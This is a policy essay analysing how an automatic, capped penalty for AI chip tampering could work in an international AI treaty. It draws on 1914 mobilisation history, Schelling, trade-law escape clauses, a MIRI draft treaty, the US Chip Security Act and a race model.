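People who fear automatic responses often cite the summer of 1914. After the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne was assassinated, Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia, Russia backed Serbia, and Germany backed Austria-Hungary. On July 30 Russia ordered its whole army to mobilise. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France before Russia's slower mobilisation was complete, so the German generals thought they could not wait. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor called the result "war by timetable". On this view, each government had prepared a response that it could not delay or reduce, and together these plans led to a war that Europe's leaders might have avoided.

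Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debated the causes of the First World War in *New Light on 1914?*. Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military plans overwhelmed diplomacy, partly because there was so little diplomacy. Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, made a late attempt to mediate, but the continental powers gave very little thought to the terms of a settlement. Trachtenberg also argues that the military steps cannot be separated from the bargaining, because the growing danger of war pressed governments to compromise.

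The Russian decisions support the view that leaders knew what they were risking. At meetings on July 24 and 25, Russia's government approved measures that would speed up any later mobilisation. It hoped to keep them secret, and Trachtenberg infers that the government knew the measures might provoke Germany.

In their replies to Trachtenberg, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker place more of the blame on Germany. Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it expected Russia to become too strong to fight later. If so, the exact order of the mobilisations hardly matters. The National Interest's *The Great War* also calls the timetable explanation mistaken, but adds that it had considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

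If Trachtenberg or Copeland is right, 1914 is a poor example of military plans taking control away from leaders who wanted peace. The plans may still have made the crisis harder to stop by rewarding speed. *Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) describes a growing belief before the war that attackers would have the advantage and that wars would be short. Governments that believed this would have seen each day of delay as a loss.

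A penalty for chip tampering would be dangerous if either side gained by acting first. Suppose a state learns that its chip licences will expire in ten days. If it plans to use its AI systems for a retaliatory cyberattack, it has a reason to launch the attack while the chips still work. A penalty that left its existing military and civilian systems running would create less pressure to attack early.

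### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat may be effective because it carries some risk of escalation. During the Cold War, neither superpower could believably threaten to start a nuclear war deliberately over a limited dispute. Schelling pointed out that either could still threaten to do something that might lead to war by accident, such as sending troops into a confrontation that neither side fully controlled. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never choose a catastrophe might accept a 1% risk of one, and its rival might give way to avoid the same risk.

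The numerical example can include this effect. The target state gains 3 from tampering and loses 5 if punished. If a spiral would also cost it 100, the penalty has to follow tampering with a probability above 3 ÷ (5 + 100x):

| Chance that the penalty starts a spiral | How often the penalty must follow tampering to deter it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 17% | 14% |

A government that removed any risk of its penalty starting a spiral would therefore have to impose the penalty more reliably. Reducing the chance of a spiral from 10% to zero triples the required probability of imposing the penalty, from 20% to 60%.

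However, an automatic penalty is a poor way to use this kind of risk. In Schelling's version, the danger rises gradually and either side can end it by giving way. Two states that have bound themselves to retaliate still face the danger but can no longer end it that way. An innocent state also cannot stop a penalty by ending its tampering, because it has not tampered. The extra risk has no effect on tampering that a government did not order, but it makes the response to that tampering more dangerous.

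### Why a fixed penalty may provoke less

Without an automatic penalty, leaders who find tampering may ignore it, or they may improvise a harsh response under pressure from the public or the military. The target state then has to guess how far they will go, and may prepare for the worst.

Suppose that an uncommitted enforcing state responds to tampering in one period out of ten, which is too rarely to deter the target state. Each response brings the enforcing state a loss of 3 and a 5% chance of a spiral that adds a loss of 100. Its average loss per period is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (3 + 5) = 1.7, compared with 1 if it never responded. The state would be better off committing as long as each automatic penalty had less than a 31% chance of starting a spiral, up from 17% when the alternative was never to respond. If a known penalty is also less likely to start a spiral than an improvised one,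 the case for commitment is stronger.

With a published schedule, the target state knows what penalties to expect and, if the treaty sets a limit, what they cannot include. A penalty that the treaty applies to every member is also weaker evidence of a new hostile policy. Leaders on both sides can tell their publics they had no choice. The enforcing government can point to the treaty, and the target government can say it is accepting terms it agreed to years ago. This excuse is less convincing if the enforcing government had to start the procedure itself or could have waived the penalty.

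Trade agreements partly support this view. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government that temporarily raised a tariff to protect an industry had to compensate its trading partners or accept equivalent barriers from them. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) note in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* that governments have rarely retaliated against violations of trade rules. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), which succeeded GATT, retaliation requires a formal finding, and governments often settle before it begins. But a tariff seldom threatens a country's survival, and states may be much less patient about losing the use of their AI chips. Iran's fairly mild response to the snapback also fits this view, although it had few ways left to retaliate.

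A penalty known in advance also has a drawback. If the target state values a forbidden model more than avoiding the penalty, it can stockpile whatever the penalty would cut off and then develop the model. An unpredictable response would be harder to prepare for.

### Caps, delays and repairs

The simplest protection against a spiral is a cap on the penalty, together with a rule that the penalty does not increase if the target state retaliates. The chain then ends with the target state's retaliation, which the enforcing state may struggle to leave unanswered if it is severe. The cap also limits deterrence. In the numerical example, a penalty of 5 must follow tampering 60% of the time to deter it, while a penalty of 4 must follow it 75% of the time. A penalty of 3 or less can't deter tampering unless the target state also fears a spiral.

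Delays give leaders time to correct a mistake and to talk before either side's rule takes effect. They also help a violator that can keep using altered chips while it waits. If each month of delay adds 1 to the violator's gain, a two-month delay raises that gain from 3 to 5, and even a certain penalty of 5 no longer deters. Inspectors could limit this gain by sealing the suspect chips during the delay, though an innocent state would then lose the use of a few machines.

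Delaying a penalty is only useful if somebody can stop it before the delay ends. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* suggests how to choose the voting rule for stopping it. In its model, several parties divide a benefit and can commit to rejecting any share below some minimum. If every party has to agree, such commitments can always lead to wasteful deadlock, but under any majority rule they do not. Letting a majority suspend a penalty would similarly prevent a single committed state from prolonging an escalation. But a majority that fears the target state could then suspend penalties that should go ahead, so requiring a larger majority might be safer.

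A cure period lets the target state avoid the penalty without retaliating, but it can make tampering a low-risk gamble. Suppose a state gains 3 units of benefit from tampering and keeps all of it unless it is caught. If getting caught means losing half of that gain and another 1 unit to repair the chips, the state still comes out 0.5 ahead. To deter tampering, the cure has to take away more than the gain, perhaps by making the state delete any model it trained on the altered chips and accept extra inspections. The state may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. Cure periods therefore suit faults such as a missing log better than a completed training run.

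Reversible measures, such as letting licences lapse, allow the target state to regain its computing power by cooperating. A state whose chips have been destroyed has less to lose by continuing the fight. But if the loss of 5 assumed a year without chips and the target state expects to use them again after six months, its expected loss is only 2.5, which is less than its gain. It may also retaliate to bargain for an early end to the suspension. The treaty could set a minimum suspension length, but an innocent state would then also have to wait longer.

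### Escape clauses with a price

An escape clause lets a state temporarily set aside an obligation without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner argue that using the clause should burden a government enough to prevent constant use, but not so much that a government under severe pressure leaves the agreement instead.

In the model, two countries repeatedly decide whether to keep their trade barriers low. Political pressure at home changes unpredictably, so the amount a government gains by breaking the rules, B, varies from period to period. A government that breaks the rules can accept a penalty, k, to use the escape clause and return to cooperation in the next period, or it can refuse the penalty and end cooperation permanently. K is the largest penalty it would accept to preserve the agreement. If k is no more than K, the government complies when B is below k and uses the clause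 when B is higher. If k is above K, it never uses the clause and leaves the agreement whenever B exceeds K.

In an invented example, B is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and K is fixed at 9. If the penalty for using the clause is 3, the government uses it in 70% of periods, and the agreement achieves little. If the penalty is 8, the government uses the clause in 20% of periods. If the penalty is 9.5, the government never uses the clause, but it has a 10% chance of leaving the agreement in each period and a 65% chance of having left after ten periods.

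No outside authority has to collect the payment. A government that wants to stay in the agreement pays visibly, and an international body only has to confirm to the others that it has paid. The other side tolerates the breach because it may want to use the escape clause itself one day. Rosendorff and Milner add that escape clauses make agreements easier to conclude. They cite Fearon's argument that states bargain harder and take longer to sign when they expect an agreement to last. A state that knows it can get temporary relief has less reason to hold out for perfect terms.

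American trade law gives some idea of how having to compensate trading partners affects how often governments are asked for protection. Industries can ask for it under the ordinary escape clause, or they can accuse foreign companies of dumping, which means selling at unfairly low prices. A government has to compensate its trading partners when it uses the escape clause, but not when it acts against dumping. Rosendorff and Milner count 92 escape clause cases between 1975 and 1990, and 77 dumping petitions between 1994 and 1999, roughly twice as many a year. The periods differ, so compensation may not be the only reason.

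Most trade agreements have escape clauses, but the American-Soviet agreements of the 1970s that limited long-range nuclear weapons did not. If an escape clause in a chip agreement let a state pay to run unmonitored chips for a month, the state could keep any model it trained in that time. It would be safer to give the escape clause to the enforcing state, which could pay to skip a penalty that it thought would start a spiral of escalation.

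In the numerical example, an enforcing state that skips the penalty after real tampering loses 1 + k, where k is the added loss for skipping. If it imposes the penalty, it loses 3 + 100x, where x is the chance it assigns to a spiral. It will therefore skip the penalty whenever x is above (k − 2) ÷ 100. If k is 7, it imposes the penalty when x is below 5% and skips it otherwise. If k is 2 or less, it always skips, so the commitment has no effect.

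The target state can exploit this by making a spiral look likely, for instance by moving troops or passing a harsh retaliation law. If inspectors catch 90% of tampering and the enforcing state skips 30% of penalties, 63% of tampering is penalized, which is just enough to deter it. If the enforcing state skips 40%, the figure falls to 54%, and tampering is worthwhile unless the target state also fears a spiral. A higher price for skipping penalties would make the enforcing state harder to frighten, but it would then impose some penalties that it considered more likely to start a spiral.

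## What would an automatic penalty for chip tampering look like in a treaty?

One of the most detailed drafts of an AI treaty sets short deadlines for answering an accusation but does not predetermine what happens afterwards. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Under Article XI, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, allows ten days for an explanation.

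If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can turn to an Executive Council. If the council finds a violation, it "can take actions", such as requiring more monitoring, making the state give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. But the council has no deadline for reaching a finding and no duty to take any of these actions.

The council's first members are the United States and China, and it can act only by consensus. If a third state breaks the agreement, the two could respond quickly, and few governments could resist them both. But if one of them accuses the other, the accused state can block the finding. It can also prevent inspectors from gathering evidence, because a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) needs consensus too. Even if the accused state agreed to a visit, it could reject individual inspectors.

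### Permission to act alone

For disputes between the two powers, the draft therefore relies mainly on Article XII, which lets a party act without the council's approval. A state with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement may take "protective actions". These include sabotaging the project through cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, the state should first try milder measures such as trade sanctions and visa bans. It must publish the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping it. It does not have to prove intent, because Article II requires parties to assume that unauthorised AI development above the agreed limits is aimed at superintelligence.

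Under Article XII, the other parties should also not retaliate against "measured" protective actions. Unlike an automatic penalty, the article leaves the enforcing state free to do nothing and is meant to restrain the target state instead. The target state's promise not to retaliate is hard to believe because it covers only necessary and proportionate actions, and a government whose data centre has just been bombed will say that the attack was neither. The council is supposed to review each action afterwards, but the United States or China could veto any criticism of its own actions.

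The draft does contain reversed defaults, which block an activity until it is approved, but they apply to permissions, not penalties. Medium-sized training runs need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Any movement of AI chips, within a country or across a border, needs 14 days' notice and the approval of the agreement's technical body. In their notes on withdrawal, the drafters also mention stronger tools, including kill switches in each other's data centres and expiring licences that several states must renew. They left these out of the articles to keep to minimal methods of deterrence.

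Other proposals include similar tools. In Koopmanschap and Barten's survey of eight proposals, seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches and three include operating licences. The survey does not cover penalties.

The survey also suggests that a penalty would have the firmest evidence if it depended on alarms from registered chips in known buildings, which avoids much of the difficulty of finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI needs less computing power. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

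### The US Chip Security Act

American legislators have been working on the narrower problem of learning when somebody has diverted or altered an exported chip. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. Under the bill text published by the House Select Committee on China, the Commerce Department "shall require" licensed exporters to promptly report credible information about tampering, including failed attempts.

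That duty became optional in a new version that Huizenga offered on June 28, 2026, as an addition to the annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the department a year to write a final rule, which "may include" a duty to report. The rule would have to allow companies reasonable time to check or repair a faulty mechanism first. The department could also waive any of the bill's requirements on grounds that include harm to American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

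Even a compulsory report would not lead to a penalty for a foreign government, because the bill treats a breach as a violation of the 2018 export control law and would punish only companies that failed to meet their obligations. The bill does not direct the department to require kill switches, and it exempts chips inside the United States, an exemption no treaty partner would accept. Rehman (2026) adds in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections are only one of several permitted mechanisms, and that the bill calls for "periodic" visits without requiring them to be random. An owner who knew the schedule could move altered chips off-site beforehand.

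The bill has wide support in Congress but is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). In July, Senator Banks' office reported that it would go into the Senate's defence bill with two other chip measures (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). China objected (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026), and Semafor reported in August that the White House also opposed the three bills. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), but Congress had still not settled the final text.

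### Can the threat of collapse replace a penalty?

Aarne and Petrie asked whether an agreement could hold if the only penalty for breaking it were its own collapse. In their model, where two blocs start to race as soon as either detects a violation, neither has a reason to cheat first if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

The 1 is the value to each bloc of keeping the agreement. The other terms are:

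- U(W), the value of winning the race, compared with keeping the agreement
- P(doom), the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both blocs, such as a major war or the loss of control over AI
- P(W|D), the chance that a bloc wins the race if it is the first to break the agreement

Losing and catastrophe both count as 0, so the left side is a bloc's expected value from cheating. Fast detection keeps P(W|D) near 50% because the cheater gets almost no head start.

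Setting U(W) to 1.5 and P(doom) to 0.1 gives the threshold mentioned earlier, a 74% chance of winning, because 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 and 1 ÷ 1.35 = 0.74. The P(doom) figure draws on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume that an uncontrolled race would carry a higher risk. The threshold depends heavily on how much states want to win, and it falls to 56% if U(W) is 2.

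If the race is dangerous enough, the agreement should hold no matter how large an advantage the first cheater gets. In the hardest case, a bloc is certain to win unless there is a catastrophe, so P(W|D) = 1. The inequality then becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which gives P(doom) > 1 − 1 ÷ U(W). Aarne and Petrie mistakenly give this condition as P(doom) > 1 ÷ U(W).

| Value of winning, U(W) | Danger needed, correct formula | Danger needed, printed formula |
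|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |

The printed formula is too cautious when U(W) is below 2 and too optimistic when U(W) is above 2. Aarne and Petrie think U(W) could be from 2 to 10 for a state that values extra territory and resources as much as those it already has, so the error matters for the most ambitious states. The error does not affect the 74% threshold, which comes directly from the inequality.

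Ending the agreement is a poor penalty for small violations because it also punishes the enforcing state. If detection is fast and each bloc has an even chance of winning, the race is worth 1.35 × 0.5, or about 0.68, to each. Suppose one bloc alters a few chips and gains 0.05 at the other's expense. The injured bloc would lose about 0.32 by ending the agreement, so it would rather accept the 0.05 loss.

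A small penalty avoids that choice. If it takes 0.08 from the cheater and follows 90% of violations, the expected loss is 0.072, which is more than the 0.05 gained by cheating. If the enforcing state loses only 0.01 by imposing the penalty, a modest commitment is enough to make it believable.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that real violations range from refusing an inspection to deploying an unverified model. They suggest that a cheater could regain trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. They also note that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed, which makes racing more attractive than the model implies. If losing were worth 0.2 instead of 0, the 74% threshold would fall to 70%.

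### An illustrative clause

The author invented the clause below, including its numbers, as an illustration. It assumes a council of seven states, including the United States and China.

1. A case opens on day 0 if tampering alarms at a site pass an agreed threshold, if registered chips stop reporting, or if a state refuses an inspection. The equipment alerts every member at once.
2. The state admits inspectors within 24 hours, and they seal the suspect chips. It has five days to give an explanation.
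3. The technical body draws five examiners by lot from states outside the council. By day 21 they decide by majority whether somebody tampered with the chips. Each state answers for the governed chips on its territory, unless the examiners find that somebody altered them before delivery. Refusing access counts as a finding of tampering. If the examiners miss the deadline for any other reason, the case lapses.
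4. A 14-day cure period follows. The state can hand over the altered chips, delete any model trained on them and open its other sites to inspectors. This ends the case unless somebody used the chips for forbidden training, in which case it shortens the first penalty to 30 days.
5. On day 35, the technical body stops approving deliveries of new AI chips to the state's data centres for 90 days, and inspections there double. Five of the other six council members can vote to prevent this.
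6. If the state has still not put things right by day 125, the operating licences for a tenth of its AI development chips lapse for up to 180 days. Chips that run public services are exempt.
7. All penalties end by day 305 unless the examiners make a new finding. Retaliation by the target state does not increase them. If new evidence clears the state, a common fund compensates it.
8. A state can leave the treaty with 12 months' notice. This does not stop an open case, and the state receives no new AI chips during the notice period.

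The penalty does not require any government to file a complaint, and the target state has no vote on it. Any two of the other six members can keep it in place. On the two-member council in the draft treaty, the accuser could keep it in place alone, which would give each power the kind of control a single government had over the Iran snapback. The independent examiners would then be the only protection against a false accusation.

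Pausing deliveries is a convenient first penalty because the draft already requires approval for every movement of chips. The technical body only has to withhold approval, and it can resume granting it later. The rule covers deliveries from a state's own factories because an import ban alone would hardly affect a state that made its own chips.

Suppose a state expects 20,000 new chips at the start of each month, and the penalty is a three-month pause in deliveries. The pause delays the first batch by three months, the second by two and the third by one, so the state loses 120,000 chip-months of computing. If it had run 1,000 altered chips for six months, it would have gained 6,000 chip-months of forbidden computing. With a 60% chance that the penalty follows, the expected loss is 72,000 chip-months. Tampering is then worthwhile only if a month of forbidden computing is worth more than 12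 months of ordinary computing. It might well be worth that much to a state that used a few chips to extract a powerful model, in which case this clause would not deter it.

### With China as the target state

Suppose sensors report interference with 40 chips at a commercial data centre in China, and someone really has altered them and used them for forbidden training.

On day 0, China cannot stop the alert because it goes to every member at once. China could cut the site's connection and blame a power failure, but a case also opens when a site stops reporting.

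China would have its first good chance to block the procedure on Day 1, when it could declare the building a military site and turn the inspectors away. The clause treats turning them away as a finding of tampering, so the penalty would still follow. But China could tell its public and its trading partners that it had protected state secrets, which sounds much better than cheating, and nobody would learn what the chips had done.

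If it lets the inspectors in, it has until day 5 to explain. It might blame a contractor, but the clause would still apply. It might also say that the United States planted the fault at the factory. That would be a serious defence, because China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. To check this, the examiners would have to compare the chips with others from the same production run.

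China could pressure the examiners or their governments between day 5 and day 21. It would have to win over three of the five, and it would not know their names until the technical body drew them. However, states outside the council are likely to be small, and many trade heavily with China.

China would probably lose the vote on day 35. It needs five votes, but if two council members usually side with it, two with the United States, and one is neutral, it can hope for only three.

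China could most easily defeat the penalty after it took effect. Foreign suppliers might stop their deliveries, but the technical body would have no way to stop Chinese factories from delivering chips to Chinese data centres. Inspectors at either end would probably notice the chips, so this would be an open violation, but by then China might not mind.

The foreign part of the penalty also works only if there is trade to cut off. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and a state that can't buy the chips anyway loses nothing when deliveries stop. The restored UN sanctions on Iran similarly added little to the American ones. The treaty would therefore have to reopen part of the chip trade first. This would give China a reason to join and something to lose by cheating, but the bills before Congress would tighten the restrictions.

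### With the United States as the target state

Now suppose that the 40 chips are in an American data centre. The United States could weaken the clause when it ratified the treaty. The treaty's drafters cite the 1998 law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States as a precedent for regulating private industry. But that law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and it forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. If Congress attached the same conditions to a chip treaty, an American president could turn the inspectors away on day 1 without breaking American law, and other members would count the refusal as a finding of tampering.

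A private company that owns and runs the data centre could also cause delay by asking a court to keep foreign inspectors out, and 24 hours is very little time to settle such a case. The government could then say that it wanted to comply but could not overrule a judge.

The American government would probably explain on day 5 that a company or an employee had acted alone. This may well be true, but the clause holds the United States responsible anyway. The examiners would have to finish their work by day 21. If the chips could not leave the United States, the examiners would have to work there, perhaps in a laboratory that the American government could search or close.

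In the vote on day 35, the United States, like China, could expect only about three of the five votes it needed. After that, the pause could hurt the United States more than China. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Two of the three memory firms are South Korean.

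But Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would then have to withhold chips and equipment from the United States, which helps to protect them. Miller found that American sanctions worked best on states that depended on the United States, whereas here the enforcing states would depend on their target. If Washington persuaded them to keep shipping, it could escape the penalty without winning a vote or openly breaking the treaty. Taiwan poses a further problem because China claims the island. The drafters suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it, but China would then have to trust that declaration with its own security at stake.

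One remedy would be to hold all new chips in a warehouse in a neutral country for three months before delivery. Suppliers would already have handed over the chips when a case opened, and the warehouse would release them only with the technical body's approval. With 20,000 chips arriving each month, about 60,000 would always sit idle, even if nobody cheated. Both powers would also have to send their domestically made chips abroad and bring them back, which they might refuse to do.

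On day 125, the United States could block the second penalty through its chip designers. American companies design many of the world's AI chips and write their low-level software, and the government could order them to issue an update that ignored expired licences. Requiring signatures from several states would not prevent this. China could do the same with chips designed by its own companies. Aarne and Petrie worry about such flaws because a state that suddenly freed its chips could gain a large lead while its rivals were still bound by the rules.

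Either power could also leave the treaty, and a penalty makes leaving more attractive. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a bloc with an 80% chance of winning the race values racing at 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the 1 it gets from the agreement. They suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to keep the stronger side in. If a penalty instead reduces the value of staying from 1 to 0.9, a bloc does better by leaving once its chance of winning is above 67%, rather than 74%. The cap in the clause therefore protects the treaty as well as the target state, and it matters most when the target state is ahead in AI.
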